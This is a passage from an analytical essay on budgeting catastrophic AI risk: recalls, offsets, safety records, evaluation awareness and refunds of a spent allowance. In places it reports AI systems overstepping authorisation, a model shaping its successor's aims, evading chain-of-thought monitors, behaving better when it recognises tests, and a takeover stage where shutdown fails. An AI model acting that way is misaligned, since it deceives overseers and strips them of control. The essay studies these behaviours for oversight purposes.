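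Even the 8.8 months assumes that the hazard falls fourfold at once. At Gan's fastest rate of learning, with all computing power on safety research, a fourfold cut takes 5.9 months. If half of the programme's hazard comes from the system it is already running, that system uses up 0.016 of the allowance over those months, even as the hazard falls. That leaves 0.006, enough for 2.4 months of further development. At the ordinary level of safety research, the cut would take 16 months, and the running system would use up twice the allowance that remained at the start. The programme can keep the full 8.8 months only by switching the system off during the research.

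Continued safety progress could in principle keep the remaining allowance from ever running out. If the hazard started at 0.01 a month and halved every 1.5 months, all future hazard would add up to 0.022. At Gan's fastest rate, the hazard would halve every 2.9 months, for a total of 0.042 and a lifetime risk of about 12 percent. These figures again depend on guesses about productivity.

### Danger that has already been set in motion

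The reasoning so far depends on past risk being settled once the period has passed without harm. Latent exposure is the exception, because it may still cause harm and later work can sometimes remove it.

The easiest case is a flawed system that still runs on the developer's own computers. The AI Futures Project considers a company that catches its model trying to train a successor to share the model's aims instead of the developers'. Slowing development would probably help, but the group thinks the company should withdraw the model and wait until it has good protections. It wants companies to name in advance a person with the authority to do this. Withdrawal ends the state hazard from that system but doesn't undo what the system did while it ran. If the model had already influenced its successor, the company would have to withdraw the successor too.

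Withdrawal also has to come in time. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI takeover would probably happen in stages, including one at which a company's chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre. After that point, the company can no longer withdraw its AI.

Stolen or published model weights are much harder to deal with. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model. Removing published weights from a website stops new downloads but leaves every existing copy in use, and a thief has no reason to give up a stolen copy. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies' security is far from good enough to stop foreign governments, so if a company races to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Rivals can also train their own models on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation,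 which leaves no copy to recover.

Carbon removal is simpler than recalling model weights because it doesn't matter which tonnes of carbon dioxide are removed. Nobody has to find the molecules that a particular factory emitted, and removing half of the excess achieves roughly half of what is needed. A recall of model weights has to trace every copy. If nine out of ten holders delete theirs, the tenth can make as many new copies as they like, so the recall may remove almost none of the danger.

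New safety knowledge may not make stolen copies safer either. In Gan's equation, the factor e^(−S) lowers the hazard of every later model, but only because the company applies what it learns. A thief running last year's weights has only the safeguards built in at the time, or fewer if they remove them.

A developer can't undo a compromise that nobody has detected, such as the hidden flaw in power companies' software. Repairing the flaw may be easy once somebody finds it, but the danger continues until then.

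The table compares these cases with illustrative numbers. In each case, if nobody intervened, an action would add 0.03 of cumulative hazard, spread evenly over 30 months.

| Case | Already run when the developer acts | Cancelled | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed system on the developer's computers, withdrawn after 10 months | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0 |
| The same system, but a third of the danger lies in flawed code that it wrote for customers and nobody has found | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
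| Stolen or published weights, discovered after 10 months, with copies out of reach | 0.010 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Hidden flaw, found and fully repaired after 25 months | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0 |

How a recall affects the allowance depends on when the regulator deducted the risk. If it deducted the full 0.03 at release, it can return the part that covered the months after the recall. If that part was 0.020, a programme with 0.022 left would then have 0.042.

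If the regulator charges month by month instead, it has nothing to return, and the recall reduces later charges. A serious weakness is that a company may publish a model, be charged for a month or two and then close, so that nobody is charged for the remaining danger. The AI Futures Project admits that theft and distillation are hard to include in assessments that cover only the near future.

Late safety work can be more valuable if danger lingers after the 18-month period. Gan's main calculations assume that all danger ends with the period, but Gan also tests versions in which it continues and fades as knowledge grows. Slowing down near the end is then worthwhile more often, because what the company learns keeps protecting it in later years. In one version in the second paper, 82 percent of the hazard comes after the period ends, and the chance of catastrophe is still 99 percent under a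 plan that moves computing power from customers to extra safety research. Gan included that version to test the plan, not as a forecast.

The developer can also make a copy less dangerous without recovering it, for example by repairing the software that a stolen model would be most likely to attack. This lowers the hazard in the coming months and gives the regulator a reason to reduce a charge it made in advance. But the repairs could stop working if whoever holds the copy finds another way in, so the regulator should return less than it would if the developer had switched the system off.

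## Offsetting AI risk by reducing other catastrophic risks

Recalling a model or repairing a flaw reduces danger that comes from AI itself. An AI programme might also reduce dangers that existed before it, for example by speeding up vaccine development enough to stop an engineered pandemic. If it prevented more danger than it caused, the total risk of catastrophe would be lower than in a world without AI, which is the closest AI equivalent to net-negative emissions.

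### An offset in numbers

Suppose that without AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters carry a combined hazard of 0.002 a year. Over a century, that gives a cumulative hazard of 0.2, or an 18.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The AI programme adds a 6 percent risk in each of its first two years. From the third year, its systems carry a hazard of only 0.0001 a year and help cut the hazard from other disasters to 0.0005 a year. These numbers are illustrative.

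| Years since the programme began | Chance of catastrophe without AI | Chance of catastrophe with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 12.0% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 17.0% |
| 200 | 33.0% | 21.9% |

Over the century, AI adds 0.134 of cumulative hazard and prevents 0.147. Every hazard stays above zero, and the 0.124 from the first two years remains in the total. Cumulative hazard is higher with AI than without it for about 90 years, because most of the added hazard comes at the start and the protection builds up slowly.

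Reducing other catastrophic risks only makes the total risk grow more slowly than it would have without AI. This offset is therefore more like paying someone else not to emit carbon dioxide than removing it from the air, and its size depends on an estimate of what would otherwise have happened.

### When faster technology lowers risk

Economists have a general argument for expecting such offsets, which starts from the fact that a world without new technology is also dangerous. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the level of technology. Each level adds to the cumulative hazard its annual hazard multiplied by the years society spends there. At a hazard of 0.002 a year, 30 years adds 0.06 and 15 years adds 0.03. If technology stops advancing, the hazard continues forever and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Returning to the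 technology of 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

The result holds only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough that the total hazard over all time is finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is eventually certain however fast progress is, and faster progress may only bring it sooner.

For faster progress to lower risk, it also has to speed up protective technologies along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which faster progress elsewhere does not speed up safety, as might happen if safety depended on treaties that take years to negotiate. Speeding up everything else can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. They add that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower risk more than speeding up all research. Gan notes that Trammell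 and Aschenbrenner's model covers the speed of technology but not its direction.

The last condition concerns step hazard, which faster progress raises if developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn. A newer version of the paper, published in December 2025, covers both state and step hazard. According to a passage from it quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the safest growth rate may be limited but stays above zero as long as any state hazard exists. In the paper's abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further and conclude that the safest rate "may easily be high".

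The hazard may also fall as people grow richer, because extra consumption then matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more income for safety. In this model, the hazard first rises with technology and then declines, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The decline depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Long-term survival is possible in the model only if γ is above 1 and governments respond to the danger roughly as well as they could.

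The benefit must also be large enough to offset the risk from AI. In the simulation, today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes 0.011 of cumulative hazard. The AI programme in the example incurs about eleven times as much hazard, 0.124, in its first two years. To offset this, it would have to bring technology forward by roughly 80 years or more. AI could conceivably do this, but a modest speed-up in research would fall far short.

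### Does the danger ever pass?

Sceptics doubt that the hazard will fall at all. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that humanity will probably not reach lasting safety after a few dangerous centuries. Claims about the enormous value of preventing extinction depend on the hypothesis that it will.

If the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, the future would be worth only four more centuries like this one on average, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth a tenth of a century. If the risk fell to 0.1 percent after two centuries at 20 percent, the same cut would be worth about 16 centuries. Its value drops to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 1.6 if the period lasts two but the later risk is 1 percent. The cut is therefore worth many centuries only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk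 is very low.

The same doubt applies to a developer that claims its AI will end the dangerous period. In the example, hazards of 0.0006 a year remain even with AI's protection. The chance of catastrophe reaches 52 percent after 1,000 years, compared with 86 percent without AI. This is a large improvement, but if the hazards never fall further, the offset only postpones the catastrophe.

Thorstad has also criticised the Kuznets curve. According to a forum *Summary* of his later paper *High risk, low reward*, he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treated consumption as the source of danger, when the worst dangers probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids this problem. It does let the hazard depend directly on technology, but it still assumes good policy. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*,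 pointed out that a country afraid of conquest may spend heavily on dangerous technology however rich it becomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and a race between AI developers could be such a failure.

### How much risk is worth accepting

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for AI's benefits. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance a year of ending humanity. Because the percentage gain is ten times the percentage risk, the gamble is worth taking as long as people value a year of life at less than ten years' consumption. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about six years' consumption, so the gamble is worth taking now, but it stops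 being worth taking once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten.

When to stop running AI depends heavily on γ. At γ = 1, people should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the extinction risk is 2 percent a year, they should not start at either value of γ.

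Jones then treats the danger as a single gamble and asks what happens if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting when AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
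| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives count for so much because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", and only their sum matters to an individual. This seems a strong argument for offsetting AI risk, since a lower chance of dying from any other cause could make up for a higher chance of dying from AI.

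The model reaches this result by assuming that the death of 10 percent of people is as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones points out that many people would reject this assumption, and doing so would lower the acceptable risk. The assumption also doesn't fit an allowance for extinction risk, which limits the chance of losing humanity and all later generations. A cure for heart disease would save millions of lives but hardly change that chance. Such a cure may be a reason to grant a larger allowance, but strictly speaking, only reducing other existential risks can offset the risk from AI.

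*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger spans 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of output a year on prevention. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 percent of output a year is worthwhile even if the benefits to future generations are ignored.

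These figures hold only if the spending works. If it removed only a tenth of the 1 percent risk, it would be worth about half a percent of output a year. The same calculation applies to pandemics and nuclear war, so a government that wanted the most safety for its money would spend it on whichever danger it could reduce most cheaply.

### Who runs the risk and who gets the protection

A programme that lowers total risk still imposes a new danger on people to relieve them of an old one. Philosophers have discussed this mainly through carbon offsets. On one view, someone who offsets their emissions is in the same moral position as someone who never emitted. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) rejects this view, under which the average American could keep emitting more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt by paying $210.

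Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, argue that an action that reduces risk can sometimes make another, excessively risky action permissible. One way to offset is to sequester, which Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022) describes as removing as much carbon as one emitted. Another is to forestall emissions that someone else would have caused. Barry and Cullity think that sequestering often makes the original action permissible and that forestalling usually does not. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that the distinction matters this much and proposes a different test.

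If Barry and Cullity are right, the distinction between sequestering and forestalling matters for AI. Recovering a stolen model resembles sequestering because the developer removes danger it created, while preventing a pandemic resembles forestalling because the danger comes from another source.

In another dispute, the philosopher Orri Stefánsson objected that emissions may harm some people while the offset helps others. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply that changing who suffers harm is different from worsening anyone's prospects. In a later paper, *Another Shake of the Bag*, they compare offsetting to shaking the bag before a lottery draw, which may change which ball comes out but doesn't worsen anyone's chances.

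AI passes this test better than carbon in one respect, because extinction threatens everyone alive. But people live through different parts of the century. In the example, the programme raises the chance of dying in a global catastrophe from 3.0 to 12.7 percent for a 70-year-old who would otherwise live another 15 years, and lowers it from 17.3 to 16.8 percent for a newborn who would otherwise live to 95. If the cumulative hazard over the first two years were 0.03 instead of 0.124, the total hazard would fall below the level without AI after 23 years, and most people alive today would gain.

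In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey defends offsets that help people other than those put at risk. Someone who has wrongly endangered a wealthy neighbourhood may have more reason to save lives threatened by malaria than to compensate the residents, because the residents were already unjustly advantaged. This argument is harder to apply to AI, since AI endangers the world's poorest people as well as its richest.

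Nobody has asked either group for consent. In Jones's model, poor people should accept much more risk than rich people in return for higher living standards, so no single trade-off between risk and benefit would suit everyone. A democratic decision is weaker than individual consent, but much better than a developer deciding for everyone.

The people endangered also have to rely on a forecast, because the AI risk arises during the first two years, while nearly all of the protection comes later and may never come. If there is an even chance that AI fails to reduce the other hazards at all, the average risk over the century is 22.7 percent, compared with 18.1 percent without AI.

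### Should an offset count against the allowance?

The best reason to count offsets is that people want to survive, whatever the threat. A 10 percent limit on AI risk would forbid the programme in the example even though it lowers total catastrophic risk over the century. Regulators who ignored that benefit could leave the world in greater danger in order to keep AI risk small.

Credit would also encourage companies to reduce other catastrophic risks. According to a lecture on the Australian Treasury (2026) website, markets and governments probably spend too little on preventing extinction because the benefits go to the whole world and to future generations. An AI company that prevented a pandemic would receive little of the value. If it could count the prevention against its allowance, it would have a reason to do more such work.

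Credit for reducing other risks is hard to verify because nobody can observe the pandemic or war that did not happen. If the original hazard from other disasters were halved to 0.001 a year and AI still removed three quarters of it, the protection over the century would be only 0.074, far less than the 0.134 that AI adds. A developer seeking credit would therefore have a reason to overstate how dangerous the world is without its AI. It might also claim a reduction that a health agency and a vaccine maker had already claimed. AI can increase other dangers too, for instance by helping someone engineer a pathogen, and an honest account would have to subtract those increases.

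The stronger programme may also need to be compared with a weaker AI system rather than with a world without AI. Suppose a weaker system would add 0.02 of cumulative hazard over the century and, after two years, would cut the hazard from other disasters to 0.0008 a year. The risk over the century would be 9.7 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the stronger programme. Most of the protection would have been available without most of the danger, so the stronger programme should be credited only with the small amount of extra protection it provided.

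These objections weigh more heavily against crediting a developer's account than against considering offsets at all. A public authority that sets an allowance can compare several programmes, include their effects on pandemics and war, and choose a higher limit if the evidence supports it. A developer that has already exceeded the limit is asking for permission to run more AI risk because it has reduced a different risk. The protection is valuable whether or not the developer gets that permission. In the example, the protection comes from existing systems that carry a hazard of 0.0001 a year, so the authority could let the programme keep using them against pandemics while refusing to let it train a stronger model.

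## Evidence that would show a safety gain

A developer that claims to have demonstrated safety may mean that its systems have become less dangerous or that they were never as dangerous as the regulator assumed. If they have become less dangerous, the remaining risk allowance will last longer, but the risk already counted against the developer stays the same. If they were never as dangerous as assumed, the regulator counted too much risk and can correct the total by re-estimating it.

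In the running case, the regulator has charged the programme 11.6 percent for its first two years, against a lifetime allowance of 10 percent. Suppose investigators show that the hazard in those years was only half what the regulator assumed. The cumulative hazard then falls from 0.124 to 0.062, and the total risk falls to 6 percent. The 10 percent allowance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, so the programme has 0.043 left.

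Evidence that a system has become safer can be a reason to raise the amount of past risk counted against the allowance. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement of a new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its users authorised. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If these results hold outside the test, the new model is safer, but a regulator that had assumed the old model overstepped 10 percent of the time would also learn that it had previously counted too little risk against the allowance.

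To show that past risk was lower, a developer needs evidence about the systems it was running at the time. It could test a stored copy of the old model and find that the model lacked a dangerous ability, or produce network records showing that nobody copied it, but it could do neither if it had deleted its old models and logs.

### Revisions of the carbon budget

Climate scientists have revised the remaining carbon budget in both directions. The IPCC put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Three years later, the annual update by Forster and colleagues put it at 250 billion. People had emitted about 120 billion tonnes in between, so the other 130 billion of the reduction came from re-estimation. The 2026 update added back roughly what people had emitted in the previous year.

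Revisions to the carbon budget are credible partly because scientists publish their methods and report the result whether the budget rises or falls, and because no emitter decides when a revision takes place. These revisions mainly change the estimated warming per tonne and barely change the count of emissions, whereas a revision to an AI risk account could change every entry.

### What a clean record proves

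The evidence a developer will most naturally offer is that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a programme has a fixed chance p of catastrophe each month, independent of other months. The chance of n clean months in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the monthly risk, which is the highest p that would still produce such a record one time in 20. For small p, this bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

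A record alone would need about 300 clean months, or 25 years, to support a limit of 1 percent a month. The running programme has 24 clean months, which support a limit of only about 12 percent a month. The regulator counted its risk as about half a percent a month, and confirming that from the record alone would take nearly 50 clean years.

The programme's record of two years without a catastrophe is also nearly useless as evidence for a refund. If the regulator's charge was right, the programme had an 88 percent chance of surviving those years. If the true hazard was half as large, it had a 94 percent chance. A regulator who began by thinking the two equally likely would now put 51.5 percent on the lower hazard. Survival is stronger evidence against very high estimates. Someone who thought a 75 percent and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months equally likely should put 79 percent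 on the lower figure if the 18 months pass safely. Latent exposure could still cause a catastrophe later.

Self-driving cars have the same problem, even though there is much more data on them. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. The research organisation RAND calculated that showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. In slides for a talk, Strigini (2021) converts this into 100 cars driving continuously for 12 and a half years at 25 miles an hour. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the safety of machine-learning components, also calls demonstrating safety by mileage impractical for rare catastrophes and favours combining tests, field data and near misses.

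Counting near misses could considerably shorten the wait for evidence. Suppose that AI can cause a catastrophe only after escaping its developer's control, and that one escape in ten leads to a catastrophe. Thirty months without an escape would then support an upper bound of 10 percent on the monthly chance of an escape, and therefore 1 percent on the monthly chance of a catastrophe. But the one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the calculation fails if some escapes go unnoticed. The real record is not free of escapes either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

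### Confidence from before the record began

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much an accident-free record adds to the confidence people had in a system's safety before it went into operation. They use self-driving vehicles as their example, and express the earlier confidence as a probability that the system has no fault that could ever cause an accident. If the system does have such a fault, they assume it is the kind that would make the record most misleading.

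Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that a system has no such fault, and want to know whether it will run safely for five times as long as it already has. In the worst case for this calculation, a fault would have about a 70 percent chance of staying hidden through the existing record and a 12 percent chance of staying hidden through both the record and the later period. The chance of a clean record is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.97, and the chance that both the record and the later period are clean is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12, or 0.912. Dividing 0.912 by 0.97 gives 94 percent confidence that nothing will go wrong in the later period.

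The table applies their results to a programme with 24 clean months. It gives the earlier confidence a regulator would need in order to be 95 or 99 percent sure that the next period will also be clean.

| Next period | Earlier confidence needed to be 95% sure | Earlier confidence needed to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 month | 7% | 53% |
| About 5 months | 50% | 86% |
| 12 months | 72% | 93% |
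| 24 months | 82% | 96% |
| 10 years | 92% | 98% |

Without an operating record, a regulator who wanted to be 99 percent sure that a system would not fail in the next month would need to start out 99 percent confident that it had no fault. After two years without a failure, 53 percent initial confidence is enough, and the regulator does not have to wait 25 years. For predictions over long periods, the record adds almost nothing, and the regulator relies on its initial beliefs. In the car example, 90 percent confidence that the vehicles are 100 times safer than the target cuts the distance needed from 275 million miles to 69 million.

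It is hard to justify even 53 percent confidence that an advanced AI has no catastrophic flaw. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) think that confidence in having no faults is plausible only for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes when it detects a fixed obstacle. For complex systems they suggest a weaker claim, that the failure rate is probably below some small limit. This claim helps only over periods short enough that failure at that rate would be unlikely. Experts have also been badly wrong about safety before. Early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. The paper also cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

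The method also measures experience by amount of operation, not calendar time. If a company runs ten times as many copies of its model as before, two years of clean experience equal only 2.4 months of operation at the new scale. Bishop and colleagues suggest using this to decide how fast a fleet of vehicles may grow, and an AI regulator could limit the number of copies in the same way.

### Why a changing system weakens the record

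All these calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same. This can be true of a truck that follows a fixed route in a mine, but not of a car whose maker updates its software every few weeks. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues think the calculations apply only over the short periods between updates. The conditions of use also have to stay the same, so a summer's driving is poor evidence about winter.

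A developer can keep some of a system's old operating record by showing that each change left the system at least as safe as before. The earlier safe operation then counts as if it had been the new version's, and any error is on the cautious side. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work of this kind, which uses experience from before a change to strengthen a safety claim when there is little data from after it.

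This method suits advanced AI poorly because developers change their models to make them more capable, and a more capable model can do harm that the old one could not. In Gan's scenario, most of the hazard falls in the last three months, so a clean first year is weak evidence about that period. A developer that wants its old record to count must first prove that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, which is roughly what it hoped to prove with the record.

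The record is better suited to re-estimation, because the old models produced it and their properties no longer change. But the developer operated each one for only a few months, which is too short to show much.

### A catastrophe that nobody survives

Engineers can examine a crashed car, but if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it. Every record anyone can examine will therefore show no extinction, and some researchers think this makes survival worthless as evidence of safety.

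Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, make the argument mainly about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. If each of 100 planets has a 50 percent chance of an eruption that kills everyone nine times out of ten, then on average 50 planets have an eruption and people survive on five of them. Only five of the 55 planets still inhabited have an eruption in their past, so an estimate based on all 55 histories would put the chance of an eruption at about 9 percent, 5.5 times too low. The error grows with the deadliness of the disaster. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates drawn from history when the event would certainly have wiped them out.

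Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out some of the evidence. Surviving planets that were lucky will see fewer eruptions than the real rate would suggest, but long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a fair estimate.

Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in 11, and life on a planet has survived 11 periods with one eruption. Among planets where life survives, a single eruption is 3.9 times as likely if the chance is one in two, so the eruption count alone would make the planet look dangerous. But life is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is one in 11. Together, the two facts favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1.

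Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. Jill would exist whatever happened here, so the argument about survivors does not apply to her. If she and a person on Earth know the same history, they have the same evidence about volcanoes, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions. The most disputed step concerns events that change how many people will ever exist. Some philosophers think we should reason differently about the odds of such events, while Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on whether an event changes that number.

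Thomas's reply is convincing on the main point, because a risk estimate should rest on the evidence people have, not the evidence they could have had. A clean record therefore counts for extinction as much as for any other catastrophe, and the 3/n rule applies. Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years, which supports a limit of about one in 67,000 a year on extinction from natural causes. The same rule supports only a weak limit on AI risk, since developers have only a few years of experience. They also can't learn the rate from failures, as carmakers eventually can, so they have to rely more on near misses and tests.

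### Tests that models recognise

Tests don't require years of waiting, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two models had similar results on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve.

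Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in 1 percent of tests. If the next version recognises 99 percent of tests but still misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks, its rate of misbehaviour in tests falls to 0.1 percent, although it is no safer in use. A regulator who accepted the scores as a safety gain would reward the developer for a model that is better at spotting tests.

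Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how people will judge or supervise it, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible with further training. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. A developer that finds no sign of metagaming might therefore have a safe model, or one whose chain of thought no longer shows it.

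Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Even if a model never oversteps in 100 trials, by the 3/n rule its true rate of overstepping in the test could still be as high as 3 percent. That figure doesn't account for the possibility that the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

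### Assessments under pressure

In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Faster progress means more step hazard. If half of the running programme's hazard was step hazard, and its models had advanced twice as fast as the regulator believed, its charge should rise from 11.6 to 16.9 percent.

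METR could find this because Anthropic gave it access to internal data. In a separate assessment that month, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This may be a good reason, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors to conclude that their AI isn't risky, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist. Anyone can check whether a company exceeded a limit on computing power, but a risk estimate is an assessor's opinion, and nobody can prove that the opinion was biased. The group worries that a badly run risk assessment system could crowd out rules that are harder to game. It also notes that a METR risk report contains no numerical estimates of risk,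 which a regulator would need to set charges or refunds.

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies share details of safety incidents and whether they trained their models to appear safer than they are. Such training would make a claim for restoring the risk allowance worthless, because the test results would no longer measure the danger.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that continually updates its estimate of an AI system's risk by comparing the system's behaviour with its predictions. This could make it harder for companies to time their assessments. But the software infers risk from observed behaviour, so its estimate could be too low for a model that behaves well whenever it expects to be watched.

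### What a safety case could add

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Futures Project considers safety-case assessments the best form of regulation if a government can run them well. According to Bishop and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator asks for a case in two parts, one showing that the developer worked to a high standard and the other giving independent evidence, including statistical tests. Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, developers update the case as they learn from operation.

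For an AI developer, the main benefit would be a better reason for the initial confidence that the calculations above require. A safety case might argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, or that its safeguards would stop it if it tried. Assessors can then test each claim separately instead of guessing at one overall number.

Separate claims would also make re-estimation more precise. Suppose a third of the running programme's charge was for the danger that someone had stolen a model. Investigators later prove that the computers holding the model had no outside connection, and that nobody could have copied it by hand. The regulator can cancel that third, which reduces the total risk from 11.6 to 7.9 percent, back inside the allowance. If investigators instead find that a safeguard failed, the regulator can identify the months that relied on it and raise the charge for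 them.

A safety case can't solve the problem of models recognising tests, because claims about what a model would do still depend on testing it. The strongest claims are therefore likely to be about things the model cannot influence, such as where its weights are stored and who had access to them. The developer also has to revise the case for every new model.

### Why refunds invite selective evidence

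A developer that can regain part of its allowance has a reason to look for evidence that its past risk was low, but not for evidence that it was high. It can understate that risk without lying. Suppose it hires five honest assessors whose estimates are typically within a factor of two of the truth, some too high and some too low. The lowest estimate will typically be less than half the true figure. If the developer submits only that one, the running programme's estimated cumulative hazard falls from 0.124 to about 0.055, and a programme over its limit appears to have nearly half its allowance left.

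The timing of reviews can have the same effect. If a developer can request a review whenever new evidence looks favourable, and nobody reviews the account when the evidence looks unfavourable, random errors will push the recorded risk down over the years. The carbon budget avoids this because it is updated every year.

A mistaken refund can also lead to undercharging later, because evidence that past models were less dangerous will often make current ones seem less dangerous too. Suppose the regulator wrongly halves its estimate of the programme's hazard. It refunds half of the past charge and then charges half the proper amount for every later month. When the programme's account reaches 10 percent, the programme has actually run a 19 percent risk.

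### Should refunds need stronger proof than charges?

Suppose reviewers are 80 percent confident that the programme's hazard in its first two years was half of what the regulator charged, and assign the remaining 20 percent to the charge being correct. The probability-weighted average risk is about 7.1 percent. A regulator that goes by this estimate would reduce the charge to match and let the programme continue. A regulator that requires 95 percent confidence before giving a refund would leave the charge at 11.6 percent.

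One reason for the higher standard is that wrongly granting a refund lets the developer run extra risk of a catastrophe that nobody can correct, whereas wrongly refusing one delays the programme and can be corrected at a later review. The developer also knows far more about its own systems than the regulator does, so the regulator should be suspicious of the evidence it receives.

On the other hand, the best estimate of 7.1 percent already includes the 20 percent chance that the original charge was right, so requiring more certainty counts the same doubt twice. If charges are easy to impose and hard to remove, the recorded risk will drift above the real risk, and developers may stop investigating their past systems because they have little to gain. Delay can also do harm, for example if it postpones a treatment for a major disease. If the regulator set a high charge because it knew little,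 evidence that removes the uncertainty ought to lower the charge.

The developer's control over the evidence seems a better reason for a higher standard than the severity of a catastrophe. A public authority can account for severity when it sets the allowance, by choosing 5 percent instead of 10, but a smaller allowance doesn't correct for the developer choosing which tests and assessors the regulator sees. The higher standard therefore makes most sense for evidence the developer has gathered itself. If independent reviewers with full access examine the whole record at fixed times, and can raise the charge as easily as lower it, the regulator has much less reason to depart from their best estimate.

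## Rules for restoring a spent allowance

Correcting a mistaken charge can restore part of a spent allowance. Nuclear regulators, software engineers and statisticians have more generous ways to restore limits that people have used up. Each system is sound because of particular facts about the harm it limits, and those facts mostly do not hold for an AI catastrophe.

### Trading risks at a nuclear plant

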